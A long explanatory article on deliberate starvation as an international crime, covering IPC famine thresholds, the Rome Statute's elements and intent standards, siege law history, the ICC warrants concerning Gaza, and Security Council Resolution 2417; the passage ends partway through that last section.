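# Deliberate starvation and deprivation of subsistence as international crimes

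## Starvation, famine and individual criminal responsibility

In international law, starvation means depriving people of what they need to survive, above all food and water, but also medicine, crops, irrigation works and other objects that lawyers call indispensable to survival. Armies have starved towns for as long as they have besieged them, and for most of that time the law allowed it. After the Second World War, an American military court trying German generals ruled that a commander could lawfully cut a besieged city off from all outside food, as German forces had done at Leningrad. States first banned the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare in 1977, in two protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), made it a war crime for which individuals can be imprisoned.

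Deliberate deprivation can also amount to other crimes in the same treaty, some of which apply in peacetime. Prosecutors have seldom applied any of these rules to starvation, and then mostly in wars. How far the rules apply outside war is less settled. No court has considered, for instance, a case in which a government spends many years diverting food, water, land and energy from people's subsistence to AI systems, on the argument that the AI systems gain more welfare than the people lose.

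### Starvation and famine

Starvation can mean the process of depriving people of food or the deaths that result, though ordinary speech tends to mean only the deaths. An army that has kept flour out of a town for a month is starving it in the first sense, even if everyone in the town is still alive. The distinction matters in court because the war crime of starvation concerns the deprivation and does not require anyone to die, while extermination, the crime against humanity of mass killing, does.

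Few people in a famine die of hunger alone. Hunger weakens the body's defences, and families who leave home to look for food crowd into camps and drink dirty water, where measles, diarrhoea or malaria kills them. Historians generally find that infection causes more famine deaths than outright starvation, with exceptions such as wartime Leningrad. Young children and old people die in the greatest numbers. This makes prosecution harder, because the accused can attribute the deaths to disease. It also explains why the list of indispensable objects includes more than food, since a hungry population dies much faster without clean water or medicine.

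Famine is a narrower term, and its technical meaning comes from aid work. Governments and aid agencies grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that began in Somalia in 2004 and has five phases. Phases 1 and 2 run from no difficulty to mild stress. Families in Phase 3 (crisis) have gaps in their diet, or fill them only by selling the things they earn a living with. In Phase 4 (emergency) the gaps are large, and very high malnutrition and extra deaths follow unless families sell off what they have left. Phase 5 begins when a household has tried everything and still has an extreme lack of food. Analysts call that "catastrophe" when they speak of a household. They keep the word "famine" for an area, and according to the IPC (2024) the area has to reach three thresholds:

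- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day, from outright starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day is equivalent to 730 per 10,000 a year, or 7.3% of the population. (Because the population shrinks as people die, the share who die within the year is 7.0%.) This is about nine times the ordinary worldwide death rate of around 0.8% a year. In a district of 100,000, it means 20 deaths a day. For children under five, the IPC's technical manual sets the threshold at four deaths per 10,000 a day, or 14.6% a year. Analysts exclude deaths from injuries, so bombing alone cannot put an area over the threshold. The manual also classifies access to safe water, from fifteen litres or more per person per day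 in Phase 1 to three litres or less in Phase 5.

In a war zone, analysts often cannot collect all three measurements. FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, a guide from a famine early-warning network, says they can then classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if the data clearly establish two of the thresholds and suggest that the area has probably reached the third. A committee of independent experts reviews the finding, and many people have already died by the time governments or international agencies publicly declare a famine. The Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that critics object that data from such places are often unreliable and shaped by political compromise.

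None of these thresholds is a legal test. International humanitarian law has no official definition of famine, and no crime in the Rome Statute requires a famine. IPC analysts grade food deprivation regardless of its causes, whereas a criminal court has to ask who caused it. A famine finding is therefore good evidence that people were dying and of the date by which officials could have known, but it does not show who was responsible. A commander can also commit the crime of starvation in a district where 15% of households have nothing to eat, even though no analyst would call that a famine.

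The latest worldwide count is in the 2026 Global Report on Food Crises, produced by an alliance of UN agencies, the European Union and several governments. In 2025, 266 million people in 47 countries and territories were in Phase 3 or worse, or in an equivalent condition. That is almost 23% of the population that analysts could assess, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). In November 2026, the World Food Programme was still using the 266 million figure, alongside an estimate of 39 million people in Phase 4 or worse, in a release carried by allAfrica as *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026). About 1.4 million people in six countries and territories were in Phase 5, up from around 155,000 in two in 2016, according to Food Security Cluster's *The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises*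 (2026).

The total is probably too low. Eighteen countries and territories had no comparable data for 2025, among them Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, which together had more than 27 million people in need the year before. Famine remains rare. The IPC confirmed four famines in the fifteen years to October 2024 (Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, Sudan in 2024), and in 2025 it found famine in both Gaza Governorate and parts of Sudan.

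Schoenthaler (2026), in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, reports that two UN agencies list 16 places where they expect hunger to deepen by May 2027, up from 13 in June. Armed conflict drives hunger in 12 of them. The other causes, which are harder to attribute to any one person, include high prices, extreme weather and a two-thirds fall in foreign aid to the five worst-hit countries between 2022 and 2025.

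### Hunger in the midst of plenty

People often starve even where there is enough food. Amartya Sen argued for examining whether people can get hold of it. He used the term "entitlement" for what a person can lawfully obtain by growing it, earning it, buying it or receiving it. When a family's entitlement no longer covers enough to eat, the family starves, however much food is in storage.

A hypothetical family of weavers needs 2 kg of rice a day. It earns 60 rupees a day and rice costs 20 rupees a kilo, so it can buy 3 kg. The harvest stays the same, but a war boom triples wages in the nearby city, the city's workers and the army's buyers bid for rice, and the price rises to 60 rupees. The weavers can now afford 1 kg, half of what they need. If orders for cloth also fall and their income drops to 30 rupees, they can afford only 500 grams.

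Sen's best-known case, the Bengal famine of 1943, roughly fits this pattern, though other scholars think Sen underrated the shortfall in that year's rice. Nobody in the example has stolen anything, which matters for criminal law. An official could starve the weavers without taking or destroying any food, by stopping their wages or closing the road to the market, and an investigator who looked only for burnt crops would miss it. But thousands of ordinary purchases can have the same effect without anyone planning it, and then there may be no one to charge. Sen also accepted that the approach fits badly where people lose their food to looting and other unlawful seizure, which causes much wartime starvation.

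### States, persons and the Court

When a government starves people, international law allows for claims against the state and prosecution of the individuals who run it. A claim against a state is usually brought by another state before the International Court of Justice, which can hear it only if both have accepted its authority. If the claim succeeds, the judges can order the state to stop and to make reparation, but they cannot imprison anyone. The claimant does not normally have to show that any particular official had a guilty mind, although genocide is an exception. A criminal prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt what one person did and what that person intended or knew. The Nuremberg tribunal justified individual responsibility in 1946 on the grounds that international crimes are committed by people rather than abstract entities, and that the law can be enforced only by punishing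 those people.

The same war can lead to cases against both a state and individuals. In December 2023 South Africa sued Israel over Gaza under the Genocide Convention. In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant on allegations that included starvation as a method of warfare.

The ICC tries only individuals who were at least 18 at the time of the crime, not states, companies or other organisations. Being head of state is no defence, although governments still dispute whether leaders of non-member states keep their immunity from arrest abroad. The crime must date from 1 July 2002 or later. It must also have taken place on the territory of a member state, or the accused must be a national of one, unless a non-member accepts the court's authority or the UN Security Council refers the situation. Even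 then, the court can act only where national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. It therefore cannot prosecute a non-member state's leaders for starving their own people within its borders unless that state consents or the Security Council refers the situation.

That gap may be growing. The Rome Statute had 125 member states in January 2025, and more have been leaving under American pressure since, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). Mark Kersten, a scholar of the court, wrote in Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) of growing signs that the remaining members were preparing to change the treaty to meet US demands. Members can also add crimes to the treaty, but a new crime applies only to the members that ratify it.

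The court can try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, as well as aggression, which concerns attacks by one state on another. A war crime is a serious breach of the law of armed conflict, so it must be linked to an armed conflict. A crime against humanity is a listed act, such as murder or extermination, that forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It can happen in peacetime, and "attack" is a technical term here that can include policies that don't involve soldiers. Genocide is distinguished by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Its definition doesn't require a war or a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

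A general who keeps flour out of a besieged town in order to starve its civilians commits a war crime. If a government does the same to a whole province in peacetime, as a matter of policy, the charge would have to be a crime against humanity. If the government aims to wipe out the ethnic group that lives there, it is committing genocide. If the victims are only its political opponents, the crime is not genocide, because a political movement is not one of the protected groups.

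### Article 30 and the scale of mental states

Grain can leave a district for many reasons, and records of trucks and tonnages look much the same whatever the reason. A conviction therefore depends heavily on what the person who gave the order intended and knew. Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets out the general rule for this mental element.

Under the first paragraph of Article 30 of the Rome Statute, "unless otherwise provided", a person is guilty only if he or she committed the material elements of the crime (the conduct, its consequences and the surrounding circumstances) "with intent and knowledge". The second paragraph defines intent. A person intends conduct if he or she means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The third paragraph defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance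 exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

In the following hypothetical cases, a district of 100,000 people has 20,000 tonnes of grain and needs about 18,000 to last until the next harvest. An official signs an order to requisition 10,000 tonnes. Trucks take the grain away, the remaining grain runs out, and thousands of people die. The cases differ only in the official's state of mind.

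| State of mind | What the official thinks when signing | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the inhabitants to starve, because they support the opposition | Yes |
| Oblique intent | Wants the grain for export earnings; has read the stock figures and knows that people will starve | Yes |
| Recklessness | Wants the export earnings; sees a serious risk of starvation, hopes that traders will bring grain in, and signs anyway | No |
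| Negligence | Wants the export earnings; never looks at the stock figures, which any careful official would have checked | No |

An official with oblique intent does not have to wish anyone harm, because knowing that people will die is enough. ICC judges have disagreed about how sure the official has to be. In 2007 the judges who sent the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to trial thought that Article 30 also covered *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept close to recklessness. Another chamber rejected that view in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. The court's Appeals Chamber took the stricter view in Lubanga's appeal in 2014, and spoke of "virtual certainty". On that reading, an official who believes there is a 60% chance of mass death and goes ahead anyway has not intended the deaths.

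Virtual certainty is a demanding standard for a crime that works through harvests, prices and epidemics, where an honest forecast is rarely certain. How hard it is to meet depends largely on which consequence the prosecutor has to prove. For a crime defined by deprivation, the prosecutor must show that the official knew the order would leave people without food. A crime defined by killing is much harder to prove, because the official must have been virtually certain that people would die.

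The words "unless otherwise provided" also allow for mental requirements different from those in Article 30. Genocide requires more, since the accused must aim at the group's destruction. Article 28 sets a lower requirement for superiors. A military commander can be held responsible for crimes by troops that the commander should have known about, which is a negligence standard. A civilian superior is responsible only if he or she knew of subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded clear signs of them.

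A requisition that runs for months can also strengthen the case against the accused. An official who signed the order in October, aware only of a risk, may by January have received clinic reports of dying children and seen no sign of the traders. If the requisition continues, it becomes hard to call that recklessness. The Elements of Crimes, the official list of what a prosecutor must prove for each offence, allows judges to infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances, so they can draw that inference from a file of unanswered warnings without a confession.

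## Starvation as a war crime

### From lawful weapon to crime

After the First World War, an Allied commission considered prosecuting the "deliberate starvation of civilians", but the plan for international trials collapsed. After the Second World War, the judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi leaders of starving prisoners of war, forced labourers and the inhabitants of occupied countries. People in a city that was still resisting had much less protection than these victims, who were already in German hands.

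In the High Command trial of 1948, an American military tribunal tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, whose army group had encircled Leningrad, and other senior officers. More than a million Russians died in the siege, as the legal scholar Dannenbaum notes in *Siege Starvation*. The judges found nothing unlawful in it. They held that a besieger could cut off "every source of sustenance from without" and could even drive fleeing civilians back so that the city's food would run out sooner. They added that they might wish the law were otherwise. The Allies had also used starvation against their enemies.

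States rewrote the laws of war in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 but left most of this in place. An army occupying foreign territory now had to make sure that the inhabitants had food and medicine. A blockading power had to let essential food through only for children under fifteen, expectant mothers and maternity cases. It could refuse even that if it had serious reasons to fear that the enemy would seize the food or gain a definite advantage from it. For example, it could stop a shipment of milk powder for a town's children by arguing that the shipment would let the enemy send its own milk to its soldiers. In a siege, the two sides had only to "endeavour" to agree on letting out the sick, the old, children and maternity cases, and had no such duty towards other civilians.

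The weakness of these rules became obvious in Biafra, the eastern region that broke away from Nigeria in 1967. Nigeria blockaded it until it surrendered in 1970. Estimates of civilian deaths, mostly from hunger and disease, run from about half a million to two million or more. Churches and the Red Cross flew food in at night, and in 1969 a Nigerian fighter shot down a Red Cross plane. The two sides argued for months over relief routes that Nigeria could inspect, while photographs of starving children appeared around the world. The 1949 rules on blockade did not help because they covered wars between states, and the single article on civil wars did not mention food.

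After the famine in Biafra, diplomats negotiated two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which in 1977 finally prohibited the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. Protocol I covers international conflicts and Protocol II covers civil wars. Article 54 of Protocol I, the more detailed rule, forbids armies to attack, destroy, carry off or disable the things civilians need to survive if the aim is to deny their "sustenance value" to civilians or to the enemy, whatever the motive. These include foodstuffs, farmland, crops, livestock, drinking water installations and irrigation works.

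The prohibition has exceptions. An army may destroy a food store that feeds only enemy soldiers. It may also attack a field or an irrigation ditch that the enemy is using for cover, unless this would leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move away. A state defending its own territory against invasion may destroy crops in the part it still controls, if imperative military necessity requires it.

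This prohibition was addressed mainly to states. The diplomats left starvation off the Protocol's list of grave breaches, the violations that member states must prosecute. Some military powers also disliked the new rules. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1985 of a "radical, if perhaps unintended" change to the law of siege and blockade, and the United States never ratified Protocol I. States did not write the crime of starvation into an international treaty until the Rome Statute of 1998. Many then copied it into their own criminal codes, so national courts can sometimes try cases that the ICC cannot. Dannenbaum counts Ethiopia among the countries whose codes cover starvation in both civil and international wars, and reports that Ethiopian and Eritrean forces used a range of starvation tactics in Tigray.

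### The elements of the crime

Article 8(2)(b)(xxv) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to be "intentionally using starvation of civilians as a method of warfare". The offender must do this "by depriving them of objects indispensable to their survival", and the article adds that this can include "wilfully impeding relief supplies as provided for under the Geneva Conventions". Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xxv) Starvation as a method of warfare*, a digest for legal practitioners, breaks the offence into four main elements:

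- the conduct took place in the context of an international armed conflict and was associated with it;
- the accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict;
- the accused deprived civilians of objects indispensable for their survival;
- the accused intended to starve civilians as a method of warfare.

An armed conflict is international when states fight each other or when one state occupies another's territory. To be a war crime, the conduct must also have a real connection with the conflict. International judges usually ask whether the conflict played a substantial part in the offender's ability to commit the crime, the decision to commit it, the way it was committed, or its purpose. A grocer who burns down a competitor's shop over a debt does not commit a war crime just because he does it during a war.

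Deprivation covers much more than blocking supply trucks. Dannenbaum lists destroying or looting livestock, crops, fishing systems, waterworks, markets and aid; attacking aid workers or civilians who go out to look for food; stopping herders from moving their animals; and disrupting the ways hungry people cope. The last two attack people's means of obtaining food, which Sen called entitlements, without destroying any food.

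Whether medicine counts as an indispensable object is less obvious. The examples in Article 54 of Protocol I all concern food and water, and the French text of the Rome Statute uses the verb *affamer*, to make someone go hungry, which also points towards food. But the list in Article 54 begins with "such as", and the crime refers to survival rather than nutrition, which can depend on medicine too, since a diabetic without insulin may die sooner than a healthy person without food. The ICC judges who issued the Gaza warrants in 2024 counted medicine and medical supplies, as well as fuel and electricity. Their ruling was preliminary, but it is consistent with the fact that most famine deaths are caused by infection.

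The phrase about relief supplies is hard to apply because the Geneva Conventions allow some refusals. Under the 1949 rules, a blockader can lawfully turn back food meant for healthy adults. Protocol I extends relief to the whole civilian population but makes it "subject to the agreement of the Parties concerned". Many lawyers argue that a party may not refuse arbitrarily, though the text does not say so. An occupying power, however, must accept relief if the population is short of supplies. The article lists impeding relief as only one example of deprivation, so a prosecutor who cannot prove a breach of the relief rules could still argue that the blockade as a whole deprived civilians of what they needed.

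None of these elements requires proof that anyone died or fell ill. Dannenbaum likewise reads the central requirement to mean that civilians must lose indispensable objects, but need not die or suffer any particular harm as a result. A prosecutor can therefore use orders, checkpoint logs and stock records without establishing whether a child died of hunger or measles, and a commander can already be guilty in the second week of a siege.

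The Elements of Crimes do not specify how severe the deprivation must be. If soldiers burn a flour convoy bound for a town with six months' supply of food, defence lawyers could argue that nobody has yet been deprived of anything indispensable. That argument would be much weaker if the town had only three days' supply.

### Must civilian hunger be the aim?

Intent is the hardest element to establish, because a besieger can claim that the target was the garrison and that the civilians' hunger was incidental. Hardly any court has applied the crime, so lawyers have had to argue about intent from the wording of the provision and from older rules.

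On the narrow reading, the crime covers only those who use civilian suffering as a weapon. The argument rests on the word "method", which suggests a means chosen to achieve something, and on "intentionally", which reinforces it. Dannenbaum finds versions of this reading in the work of Sean Watts and Phillip Drew on sieges, and in Gerhard Werle and Florian Jeßberger's textbook on international criminal law. If this reading is right, civilian hunger in a siege aimed at soldiers resembles civilian deaths in an air strike on a barracks. Such deaths can still be unlawful if they are disproportionate to the military gain. But the corresponding war crime covers only clearly disproportionate attacks, and the Rome Statute has no equivalent for civil wars. Watts and Drew also question whether the proportionality rule applies to a siege at all, because Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence.

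Michael Cottier and Emilia Richard take a less clear position on intent in a commentary on the Rome Statute. They think the wording excludes "starvation as a result of unintended mismanagement", so it would not cover an incompetent supply officer. They also think judges can infer intent when the result of blocking aid is obvious, which is close to oblique intent.

One of two separate arguments for the broad reading relies on Article 30, which accepts oblique intent. Under this standard, a general who is virtually certain that civilians will starve intends their starvation, even if he wishes they would leave. Strictly speaking, Article 30 is a default rule and does not govern the word "intentionally" in the starvation provision, but Dannenbaum argues that judges can use it to interpret the word.

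The other argument is that "starvation" is something one party does to another. On Dannenbaum's reading, to starve civilians is to deny them sustenance, so the denial itself is the deliberate act, and the prosecutor need not show that the general wanted civilians to suffer or hoped to gain anything from their suffering. This goes further than the argument from Article 30, under which the prosecutor must still show what the general knew about the effects. It also answers the claim that only the fighters are the target. A besieger who stops all food from entering a town to starve the fighters inside must deprive the whole population, and a civilian population remains civilian when some fighters live among it.

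Suppose a town holds 40,000 civilians and 2,000 fighters, and each person needs half a kilo of food a day. The town needs 21 tonnes a day and has 630 tonnes in store, enough for 30 days. When the siege begins, the garrison commander sets aside 180 tonnes for the fighters, which will last them 180 days. The civilians are left with 450 tonnes and run out on day 23. The besieging general can also work out that a plan to starve the fighters will starve the civilians months earlier.

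| The general's order | Crime on the narrow reading? | Crime on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all food, so that desperate families press the garrison to surrender | Yes | Yes |
| Stop all food to starve the fighters, knowing that civilians will starve first | No | Yes |
| Stop all food to starve the fighters, but open a road for civilians; 25,000 stay | No | Yes, for those who stay |
| Search convoys for weapons, and let in enough food and medicine for the civilians | No | No |
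| Cut off a fort holding 2,000 fighters and 30 civilian cooks | No | Probably not |

The dispute has practical effects for the second and third orders. Supporters of the narrow reading give too much weight to the open road as evidence that the general regrets the starvation of those who remain. The old, the sick and people with small children often cannot leave, and Article 54 treats forcing civilians to move as a harm in its own right. The fort falls outside the crime even on the broad reading because almost everyone in it is a fighter.

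Article 54 supports the broad reading. It lets an army destroy food that feeds enemy soldiers only if the food is *solely* for them, a limit that would make little sense if an army could freely starve soldiers and civilians together. But the detailed part of the article lists attacking, destroying, removing or rendering useless, and a besieger who turns back a convoy has arguably done none of these. The Rome Statute does mention impeding relief, but it also requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and the phrase "as a method of warfare" is ambiguous. The broad reading seems to fit the purpose of the 1977 rules better, though a defendant would have a serious argument for the narrow one.

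The choice also affects what evidence a prosecutor needs. Stock records, maps and warnings from aid agencies can show that a general knew civilians would starve. The prosecutor may need a recorded order, a witness from the general's staff or a careless public statement to show that the purpose of the siege was to starve them.

### Military necessity and societal torture

Much of the case for the narrow reading rests on military needs rather than on the text. Françoise Hampson cites a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three to five soldiers for every defender to storm a town, but only about one for every defender to besiege it. Against the 2,000 fighters in the example, an assault would take 6,000 to 10,000 soldiers and a siege about 2,000. The besieger usually has no control over what happens inside the lines and cannot tell who will eat the food it lets through, so any supplies may help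 the garrison hold out. For this reason, Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the laws of war, calls the prohibition in Article 54 "untenable in practice". Hampson argues more cautiously that if the law rules out every workable siege, commanders will keep conducting sieges and ignore the law.

These arguments have some force. UN investigators in Syria condemned "surrender or starve" sieges as disastrous for civilians, but also recorded that the sieges had succeeded in taking opposition territory. But effectiveness alone cannot make a method lawful, since states ban some methods that work. Dannenbaum argues that deciding whether necessity excuses a starvation siege requires first explaining what is wrong with starving people.

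Dannenbaum compares a starvation siege to torture carried out on a whole society, and thinks its slowness makes it worse. Starvation is usually explained as a slow way of attacking civilians. If that is all it is, the slowness seems to count in its favour, because a siege, unlike a bomb, gives civilians time to leave, the garrison time to surrender and the besieger time to relent.

The comparison between starvation and torture starts from an account of what torture does to a person. Someone threatened with losing a house unless they betray a friend faces a harder choice, but can still make it. Torture uses the body's need for the pain to stop to overwhelm loyalty, belief and love, until the victim can no longer weigh them properly. A victim who gives in under those conditions has not made a considered decision to put comfort above a friend.

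Prolonged hunger can have a similar effect. In the besieged town, a teacher who supports the defenders has promised to share all food equally with a sister's children. In the first week, keeping the promise is unpleasant but possible. By the tenth, the teacher thinks about little except food and has begun to hide bread from the children. The teacher still loves them and still supports the defenders, but the bodily need for food now works against both commitments. The same is happening to thousands of other people the town depends on to hold together. This benefits the besieger, because people this hungry will press for surrender whatever they would have decided with enough to eat.

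On this account, slowness is essential to the wrong, because hunger takes weeks to wear down a person's capacity to choose. The account also helps explain why the crime does not require a death, and why states made starvation a separate offence when murder and attacking civilians were already crimes. It also weakens the argument from necessity, because international law allows no exception to the ban on torture, however useful the information might be. If a starvation siege is wrong in the same way, its usefulness does little to excuse it.

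Siege starvation differs from torture in that a torturer normally has the victim in custody, while a besieger holds only the roads. Dannenbaum answers by treating encirclement as a form of control, which is more convincing for a sealed town than for a loose blockade. Some civilians also starve without giving up their commitments, as many did in Leningrad, though some prisoners withstand torture too. A larger limitation is that a theory of why starvation is wrong cannot settle what states agreed to in the 1998 Rome Statute. It gives judges a reason to prefer the broad reading, because a civilian suffers the same damage whether the besieger is aiming at civilians or the garrison, but judges would still have to find that reading in the treaty's text.

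### Civil wars and the 2019 amendment

Most modern wars are civil wars, and Protocol II had banned starvation in them since 1977, but the 1998 Rome Statute made starvation a crime only in international conflicts. Negotiators had a draft clause for civil wars and dropped it late in the talks, apparently by mistake. The legal scholar Rogier Bartels suggests that the clause was lost because it was next to draft provisions on disproportionate force, which had no basis in Protocol II. Dannenbaum reports that people who took part or later searched the records are less sure. Charles Garraway, who attended the conference, recalled that some governments wanted hardly any war crimes for civil wars and thought that starvation fell just below the threshold for inclusion. Matthias Lanz, who studied the records for Switzerland, described chaos and political trade-offs.

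Switzerland proposed an amendment to fill the gap, and the court's member states adopted it on 6 December 2019, about eighteen months after the Security Council condemned starvation as a method of warfare in Resolution 2417. The new Article 8(2)(e)(xix) repeats the wording of the original crime but omits the reference to the Geneva Conventions, so prosecutors in civil war cases avoid some of the argument about which relief supplies those treaties protect.

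The amendment binds only members that ratify it, starting one year after each ratifies. The court cannot try the civil-war crime if nationals of a member that has not ratified committed it, or if it took place on that member's territory. Oddly, this means the court can try foreign troops who starve a town during a civil war in a ratifying country if they come from a country outside the Rome Statute, but not if they come from a member that has not ratified.

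By early December 2026, 26 of the court's members, roughly a fifth, had ratified the amendment. New Zealand was the first, in October 2020, and Finland the latest, on 1 December 2026. The amendment is in force for 23 of them and will take effect for Ireland, Poland and Finland during 2027. All are European except New Zealand, Seychelles and Uruguay. When Dannenbaum wrote in 2022, the amendment did not cover the civil wars in Nigeria and Mali, although both countries belonged to the court, and neither has ratified it since. Since 2011, analysts have confirmed famine in Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan, which never joined the court, and in Palestine, which joined but has not ratified the amendment.

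### The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant

Palestine's failure to ratify could have affected the court's most prominent starvation case. On 21 November 2024, three ICC judges unanimously issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant. The warrants are secret, but the International Criminal Court (2024) published a summary. The judges treated the fighting between Israel and Hamas as a non-international conflict. They applied the law of international conflict to Israel's conduct towards civilians in Gaza, because Israel and Palestine have both joined the Geneva Conventions and because Israel occupies at least part of Palestine. If the judges had applied only the rules for civil wars, they could not have included the starvation charge.

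The charge covers the period from at least 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men had "intentionally and knowingly" deprived Gaza's civilians of food, water, medicine and medical supplies, fuel and electricity. They relied on the men's role in impeding aid and on their failure to facilitate relief by all available means. The cuts in fuel and electricity also made water scarcer and left hospitals less able to treat patients.

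Israel let some aid in during those months, but in the judges' view its decisions to allow or increase aid were often conditional, and were made in response to international pressure or American requests rather than to meet Israel's legal duties. The increases were in any case too small to improve people's access to essential goods. The judges could identify no clear military need for the restrictions, or any other justification under the laws of war. They also noted how long the deprivation had lasted, and a statement in which Netanyahu had linked the halt in essential goods and aid with the goals of the war.

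In the public summary, the judges did not choose between the two readings of intent, and the statement about war goals makes their preference difficult to infer. The word "knowingly" fits the broad reading, but a leader who ties a halt in food to the aims of the war may satisfy the narrow one too. The judges approved murder and other charges but not the extermination charge the prosecutor had sought, because they found that the material did not establish every element of it.

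"Reasonable grounds to believe" is the lowest of the court's three main standards of proof. Judges need "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The judges issued the warrants based on the prosecutor's material, before the defence had contested the evidence at a hearing.

Prime Minister Netanyahu denies the accusation. Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (2026) quotes him as saying, after the prosecutor asked for the warrants, that "the whole thing of a deliberate starvation policy is ridiculous". In a speech to the US Congress in July 2024, he said that Israel had let in half a million tonnes of food and blamed any shortages on theft by Hamas. Half a million tonnes over about 290 days, for some 2.2 million people, is almost 0.8 kg per person per day, which would be enough to live on. But an average over nine months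 does not show how much food got through in the worst weeks or reached the worst-hit areas, and the judges found that Israel had authorised only minimal aid. Theft would be a relevant defence if the evidence showed that it caused the shortages. At trial, both sides would have to prove or challenge these claims with delivery records, market prices and witnesses.

Israel also denies that the court has jurisdiction over the case. It is not a member, and it argues that Palestine is not a sovereign state and so cannot give the court jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, according to Opinio Juris' *The PTC Decisions on Israel’s Legal Challenges to the Arrest Warrants* (2024). The judges dismissed the challenge as premature and said Israel's consent was unnecessary, because earlier judges had already found that the court's jurisdiction extended to Gaza. In April 2025 the Appeals Chamber ruled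 that the judges had made a legal error by not dealing properly with Israel's submissions, and sent the matter back to them, according to JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel’s jurisdictional challenge* (2025). The Appeals Chamber did not decide whether Israel was right.

Two years after the judges issued the warrants, neither man had appeared in The Hague and both were still wanted, according to Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, published in November 2026. The court has no police force and depends on its members to make arrests. The next formal step would be a hearing to confirm the charges, which the Rome Statute allows without the suspect if he has fled or cannot be found. The accused must be present for a trial, however. In August 2026, Opinio Juris argued that prosecutors should seek confirmation immediately, as the best way to answer claims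 that the warrants lack evidence. There was no sign then that they planned to do so.

The court is also under pressure from the United States, which on 9 October 2026 extended its sanctions from individual officials to the court itself. American companies and individuals have six months to wind down their dealings with it (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). The American government says it wants to see progress in that time on its objections, which include the court's claim to jurisdiction over Israelis and Americans (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). The court has said that it will carry on. Even if it does, a verdict on the starvation charge is a long way off, and the dispute over intent will probably remain open until some court has to decide it.

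### When deprivation is not a way of fighting

The arguments about intent concern only people who deprive civilians in the course of fighting a war, because the words "method of warfare" exclude everyone else. On the broad reading, these words require little more than that the conduct form part of the hostilities, but this still limits the crime's scope.

Depriving civilians of what they need to survive during an armed conflict is the war crime of starvation only if it is done as a way of fighting the enemy. Suppose that a country is at war with its neighbour. In a province 600 km from the front, the water ministry diverts a river from 200,000 small farmers to data centres that earn foreign currency. The officials know from the ministry's own forecasts that the harvest will fail and people will go hungry. They have not committed the war crime of starvation, because they did not divert the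 river to fight the enemy. The diversion would count as a way of fighting if they had done it to break the farmers' support for a rebel army.

Some cases are borderline. Bridget Conley and Alex de Waal, who study mass starvation, identify nine reasons why those in power starve people, including theft, extreme exploitation and supplying an army as well as punishment and extermination. An army that strips a district of grain to feed its own troops is depriving civilians as part of its campaign, and on the broad reading its commanders could be guilty. A finance ministry that exports the same grain to repay the country's debts has a much weaker connection to the fighting, even if the borrowed money paid for weapons.

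The war crime of starvation requires an armed conflict. A government that moves food, water and energy from people to AI systems in peacetime clearly cannot commit it, no matter how many people go hungry or how well its officials understand what they are doing. The hunger may wear down a family just as Dannenbaum describes in a siege, but a prosecutor would have to charge a crime against humanity or genocide. That would mean proving things the war crime does not require, such as an attack on a civilian population or an intent to destroy a protected group.

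## Security Council Resolution 2417 and its record

Criminal trials usually begin long after people have starved, but the UN Security Council can act during a war by imposing sanctions, sending peacekeepers or referring a situation to the ICC. On 24 May 2018 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, its first on the link between armed conflict and hunger, partly in the hope of getting warnings early enough to prevent famines.

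The discussion began with a 2017 letter from Secretary-General António Guterres, as famine threatened Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Côte d'Ivoire, Kuwait, the Netherlands and Sweden led the drafting of the resolution. The adoption meeting lasted fourteen minutes, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2417 (2018), Security Council Strongly Condemns Starving of Civilians* (2018). Russia voted in favour but said that other causes of hunger, such as trade imbalances, climate change and sanctions, went beyond the Council's scope.

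### What the resolution contains

In the preamble to *Resolution 2417 (2018)*, the UN Security Council recognises that war can cause hunger directly, by driving farmers off their land or destroying food stocks, and indirectly, by disrupting markets until families can no longer afford to eat. The indirect route is close to Sen's account of how people starve when there is food for sale.

In paragraph 1, the Council calls on warring parties to obey existing humanitarian law. It repeats the protection of indispensable objects in Article 54 of Protocol I. It also calls on the parties to take "constant care" to spare markets, mills, storage sites and transport hubs. This duty is weaker but covers more of the food supply chain.

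In paragraphs 5 and 6, the Council strongly condemns the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare and the "unlawful denial" of humanitarian access. The word "unlawful" leaves open the old dispute over when a government may lawfully refuse aid.

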